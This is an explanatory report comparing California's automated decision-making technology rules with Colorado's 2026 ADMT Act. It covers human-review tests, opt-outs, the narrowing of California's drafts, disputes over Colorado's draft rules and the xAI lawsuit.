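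Under California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, the software counts as ADMT because the clerk fails the second part of the human involvement test by not analysing the other relevant information. The landlord must give notice before using the software, including a description of what the clerk does, and must explain the result on request. The landlord must also offer either an opt-out or an appeal. If only an appeal is offered, the applicant cannot avoid the scoring but can later send evidence to someone with the power to reverse the refusal. If the clerk's review met the test, these rules would not cover the decision, and the applicant would lose the notice, the explanation, and the opt-out or appeal.

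### A job application

The same software could also score job applicants, with a recruiter confirming the rejections just as quickly. Rejected applicants in Virginia, Colorado and Connecticut have no rights under their state's comprehensive privacy law, because all three laws exclude job applicants. Colorado's separate 2026 law on automated decisions covers hiring, but it too takes effect only on 1 January 2027.

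All three privacy laws list "employment opportunities" among the decisions that trigger the profiling opt-out. The phrase comes from the Washington model, but it has little effect because the laws exclude job applicants. Anyone reading only the section on profiling could easily conclude that the laws protect people from automated hiring.

California's law covers job applicants, and the recruiter's quick confirmation does not count as human involvement. But the hiring exception applies if the employer uses the software only to judge how well applicants would do the job, and the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate. The employer then has to give notice, say which exception it relies on and answer requests for an explanation, but does not have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

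The rules narrow the exception by excluding a person's interest in joining a union or looking for other work from "performance at work". Software that marks applicants down because they seem likely to leave within a year therefore probably falls outside the exception, in which case the employer would have to offer an opt-out or an appeal.

### Token review and the burden of asking

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to Mactaggart's opt-out default because most people never change a default setting. This objection is stronger for profiling than for targeted advertising, which people can opt out of by setting a browser signal once. When the Centre for Information Policy Leadership surveyed the laws in May 2024, no state required companies to honour such a signal for profiling, and New Jersey's legislators had removed that requirement from their bill. A renter who applies to ten landlords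 may therefore have to make ten requests. Many would hesitate because they need an apartment and don't want to seem difficult. California bans retaliation and makes businesses describe the alternative process in advance, which should ease this fear but does not save the applicant any work.

The opt-out need not be the only protection. Colorado requires a company to assess profiling before it begins if it presents certain foreseeable risks, such as unfair treatment or financial injury. The Code of Colorado Regulations' *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* apply this duty at all three levels of human engagement. The company must document the logic and training data, how it tests for fairness, and its safeguards. This can protect people who never ask to opt out, though it relies on the company to judge its own system honestly.

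Critics also object that a test of human involvement encourages companies to hire someone to click "confirm". This is a serious weakness in states whose laws still say "solely automated". Colorado and California address it by looking at what the reviewer does. If a company gives trained staff the time and authority to disagree with the software, the applicant gets much of what an opt-out was meant to provide.

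Proving that a review was token is the harder problem, because only the company knows how long its clerk spent on an application and what the clerk read. Individuals in the four states cannot sue under their state's privacy law to find out. A regulator could ask for records of review times and of how often reviewers overrule the software. If reviewers very rarely overruled it, the regulator would have grounds for suspicion but not proof, since reviewers would also rarely overrule software that was usually right.

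## California's automated decision rules in the debate over state AI laws

A central dispute in drafting California's rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT) was how much a human reviewer must do. The California Privacy Protection Agency's early drafts covered much of the software that helps people make decisions, but the final rules cover only software that largely replaces human decision-making. Alastair Mactaggart, whose ballot measure required the rules, sat on the agency's board and argued against the broader drafts.

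### How the California rules shrank

The California Privacy Protection Agency began gathering public comments in 2021. It invited more in February 2023 and opened formal rulemaking in November 2024, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The drafts that the board debated in 2024 defined automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) to include technology that would "substantially facilitate" a human decision as well as technology that replaced one. A bank would probably have been using ADMT under those drafts if its loan officer gave heavy weight to a program's credit score when deciding on a loan. The final text does not count this as using ADMT if the officer understands the score, considers the rest of the file and is free to disagree.

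Consumer Watchdog, a Californian advocacy group, criticised the change from "facilitate" to "replace" in *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations*. It read the new wording as limiting the opt-out to decisions that fully replace a person's judgement, and feared that companies would keep human monitors "in name only". This reading overstates the change, because the final rules still cover a decision if the reviewer doesn't understand the output or considers nothing else. But applicants lose these rights when a competent reviewer relies heavily on a score.

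The agency also cut the list of uses that the rules cover. The text it proposed in November 2024 would have given people rights over behavioural advertising, the profiling of workers and students, profiling in public places, and the use of personal data to train some systems. It would also have counted decisions on insurance, criminal justice and essential goods as significant. The final ADMT rules cover none of these uses unless they involve one of the remaining significant decisions, although some still require a risk assessment. The CCPA already let people opt out of advertising that follows them across sites, so dropping behavioural advertising mainly affected advertising based on a company's own customer records.

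The agency also removed the words "artificial intelligence" from the rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025). This brought the rules closer to the CPRA, whose instruction to regulate automated decision-making technology does not mention AI. The rules still cover any system that meets their definition of that technology, whether it is a machine-learning model that rejects loan applications or a much simpler scoring formula. But legislators in other states who wanted a law on AI as such would no longer find one in California's privacy rules.

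Most of the pressure for these cuts came from business. Miller (2024), in *California privacy regulator advances automated decision-making rules*, reported that a wide range of industry groups wanted the agency to narrow or abandon the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom also wanted narrower rules. EPIC, by contrast, testified for the broader draft in November 2024. It valued the draft's notices, explanations, opt-outs and risk assessments (EPIC, *CPPA Votes to Advance Draft Regulations on ADMTs, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity*, 2024). The cuts did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce. On the day the board adopted the final text, CalChamber (2025) predicted "significant harm" to the state's economy and complained that the board had rushed.

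### Mactaggart's votes

Mactaggart voted against the drafts twice before voting for the final rules:

| Date | Question before the board | Result | Mactaggart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2024 | Move the drafts closer to formal rulemaking | 3–2 in favour | Against |
| 8 November 2024 | Begin formal rulemaking | 4–1 in favour | Against |
| 24 July 2025 | Adopt the final rules | 5–0 in favour | For |

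The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Lydia de la Torre joined him in the first vote. He was alone in the second. According to Consumer Watchdog, he called the rules overbroad and said, for example, that using a spreadsheet did not amount to an automated decision. He also argued that the board was going further than the statute allowed and burdening businesses too heavily. Miller wrote that his objections echoed concerns from both labour and companies. By July 2025 the board had removed the references to AI and behavioural advertising, which the IAPP says helped make a unanimous vote possible.

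The text of Mactaggart's law only partly supports his argument about it. Its separate opt-out for advertising across sites suggests that the drafters did not expect the clause on automated decisions to cover advertising too. But that clause is open-ended enough to allow a broad reading by the board, even if such a reading went beyond what Mactaggart had intended.

The CPRA's limits on weakening amendments did not help supporters of the broader rules, because the opt-out from automated decisions did not exist until the agency wrote it. The agency could therefore adopt, without any amendment to the law, a much narrower opt-out than the one in its first drafts.

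### Colorado replaces its AI Act

Colorado took a different approach in Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado AI Act, which it enacted in May 2024, more than a year before California finished its rules. The act applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that played a substantial part in consequential decisions about people. Its central duty was "reasonable care" to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* describes. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

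The Colorado act never took effect. Technology companies warned that its costs would keep them from doing business in the state, while consumer groups wanted stronger regulation. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes the act's replacement as the result of several years of negotiation between the two sides. StateScoop (2026) reported that a working group set up by Governor Jared Polis delivered a draft framework in March 2026. On 14 May, Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, known as the ADMT Act, which repealed the old provisions before their start date of 30 June.

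Colorado's new ADMT Act drops the duty of care and the mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments (Davis Polk, 2026). Discrimination remains unlawful under the state's other laws. In discrimination cases, the act divides fault between the developer of a system and the company using it, and voids most contract terms that would make one pay for the other's discrimination. Colorado's privacy rules still require companies covered by the privacy law to assess risky profiling.

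Most of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) depends on whether software "materially influences" a decision. To meet this test, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options. Incidental and clerical uses don't count. A tool that only summarises documents for a person to read doesn't count either, as long as it produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result.

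The credit score the bank officer uses would therefore probably be covered in Colorado, even if the officer read the file carefully. California's rules don't cover the software if a person carefully reviews the case, while Colorado mainly makes such a review available on request after an adverse decision.

| | California's ADMT rules | Colorado's ADMT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | For-profit businesses that meet a CCPA threshold | Businesses of any size, and non-profits |
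| Software covered | Replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Materially influences a decision |
| Decisions both cover | Finance, housing, education, employment, health care | The same |
| Decisions only one covers | Independent contractors' work | Insurance, essential government services and public benefits |
| Notice before use | Detailed and specific to the decision | General; a prominent public notice is enough |
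| Explanation afterwards | If the person asks | Within 30 days of any adverse outcome |
| Opt-out | Yes, unless the business offers an appeal or an exception applies | None |
| Human review | One way to avoid offering an opt-out | On request after an adverse outcome, if commercially reasonable |

Colorado's scope will be narrower in some industries than the table suggests. Insurers covered by a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying with the ADMT Act in their insurance business, and most of the act does not apply to hospitals and other organisations bound by federal health privacy law, except as employers. The act still covers many organisations that California's rules leave out. Zweifel-Keegan points out that a company's duties in Colorado do not depend on its size.

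The explanation that follows an adverse outcome must describe the decision and the software's part in it. It must also tell the person how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. The developer must give the company using the software enough information to provide this explanation. The person can have factual errors corrected, but not opinions, predictions or scores. The act extends this right to correction to employees and job applicants, whom Colorado's privacy law otherwise excludes.

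A reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available primary evidence and not "default to the system output". In the rental example, if the clerk quickly confirmed a low score, the act would still cover the refusal, so the landlord would owe the applicant notice, an explanation, a chance to correct the facts and, if commercially reasonable, a proper human review.

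The act leaves enforcement to the attorney general and creates no right for individuals to sue. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is a tiny fraction of the California agency's budget, though that agency has a much wider job.

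### The evidence of borrowing

Colorado's change of vocabulary is the best evidence that California's rules influenced the new act. In 2024 Colorado regulated "high-risk" AI systems, but less than a year after California adopted its final rules, Colorado switched to "automated decision-making technology", the CPRA's term. The definitions also open almost identically. California's covers technology that "processes personal information and uses computation" to replace human decision-making, and Colorado's covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate an output. Colorado's drafters probably borrowed the wording, either directly or through someone else's draft, though they could have arrived at it independently.

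But California's definition also requires that the technology replace human decision-making, while Colorado's includes output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision. On this point, Colorado's law is closer to the broad drafts that California's agency dropped than to the rules it adopted.

Both texts also exclude the same fourteen ordinary technologies, from calculators and spell-checkers to firewalls and spreadsheets, with slightly different conditions. This overlap is not strong evidence of copying, because Colorado's 2024 act already had all fourteen on its own longer list, and its legislators did not need to consult California's final rules in 2026. The 2024 act had also provided for people to correct their data and, where technically feasible, appeal to a human.

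California may have influenced Colorado's new standard for reviewers. Unlike Colorado's 2023 privacy rules, the ADMT Act requires training and, where available, primary evidence, which brings it closer to California's test. But this similarity is weak evidence of influence, because the EU guidance that both states' earlier tests resemble is an equally likely source.

None of the official explanations credits California. The ADMT Act takes its definitions of "consumer" and "personal data" from the Colorado Privacy Act, with some additions, and ties the right of correction to the same law. Robert Rodriguez, a Senate sponsor of the ADMT Act, also sponsored the Colorado Privacy Act in 2021. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026), which sets out the reasons for the state's draft rules, never mentions California. It uses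 "CCPA" to mean the Colorado Consumer Protection Act.

Documents show that Colorado's law on automated decisions drew on the state's own privacy law, which follows the Washington model. California's demonstrable contribution is limited to a name and the first few words of a definition. Any evidence of a more direct influence would most likely be in the working group's drafts and correspondence.

Connecticut's 2026 AI law, the CART Act, provides even less evidence of California's influence. Under one provision, in force since 1 October, employers giving federally required advance notice of layoffs must also disclose whether AI played a part in them, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. California's ADMT rules contain no such requirement.

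### The dispute over Colorado's draft rules

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules under the new act by 1 January 2027. The first draft came out on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, followed by a public hearing on 26 October. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the rules to influence AI policy more generally, because Colorado's act applies to some kinds of data that California's ADMT rules exempt. If that proves right, states that legislate later may model their automated decision rules on Colorado's.

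The sharpest disagreement is over when software has influenced a decision. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) writes that the October draft would presume software had materially influenced a decision if its output was about the person, the decision-maker reviewed that output, and the outcome was consistent with it. A company could rebut the presumption with evidence such as an independent review of substantial other information.

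The Chamber objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who would have reached the same conclusion without the software still triggers it, and this happens more often when the software is more accurate. The Chamber also fears that companies will stop paying for human review if the rules give them so little credit for it. It wants the rules to be based instead on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence.

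The Chamber is right that agreement between a person and a program proves little, but only the company knows how its reviewer reached the decision, and an applicant who had to prove that the program influenced it would almost never succeed. The presumption makes the company produce its records, which it should have if its reviewer was careful. The presumption is a real burden, especially for small firms, but it addresses token review more directly than California's rules do.

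The Chamber also objects to the draft's timing and disclosure requirements. It wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first compliance deadline. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which the Chamber considers too vague to plan around. The draft would also require companies to name the particular data brokers, courts, schools or employers that supplied a person's data, but the Chamber wants them to disclose only the categories of source. People could also see their final scores under the draft, which the Chamber says could help fraudsters work out how a model operates.

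EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the draft rules a positive step but warned that some provisions would let companies evade their responsibilities. EPIC's counsel, Kara Williams, told the hearing that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

EPIC's stated concern in October was what companies owed to Coloradans, although it had testified in California's rulemaking two years earlier and could easily have reused arguments from there. The Chamber likewise based its arguments about influence and disclosure on the wording of Colorado's act, and it cited the Colorado Privacy Act as its model for reporting data by category. On these points it did not rely on California's narrower definition of ADMT, although that definition would have suited its members much better.

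### The xAI lawsuit and federal attempts to override state laws

A lawsuit may delay enforcement of the Colorado act well beyond January. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 to block the 2024 act before it took effect. According to JURIST, the company argued that building an AI model is expression protected by the First Amendment, and that the law would force it to change its training data and instructions to suit the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The National Law Review calls this the federal government's first attempt to strike down a state AI law under President Trump's executive order of December 2025.

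Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed to a pause while legislators worked on a replacement. The court's order of 27 April gives xAI 28 days after final rules are adopted, including rules under a replacement law, to seek a preliminary injunction. Proskauer (2026) explains that enforcement cannot begin until 14 days after the court rules on that request, and Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) adds that violations before then are protected from penalties. If Weiser adopts the rules on the last permitted day, xAI could wait until 29 January 2027 to file. The company may also need new arguments, because the duty of care it challenged no longer exists.

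In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state rules on AI or automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which threatened California's ADMT rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2025) lobbied against the moratorium before the Senate removed it. A July 2026 proposal from the Trump administration also targeted state AI laws and singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the ban.
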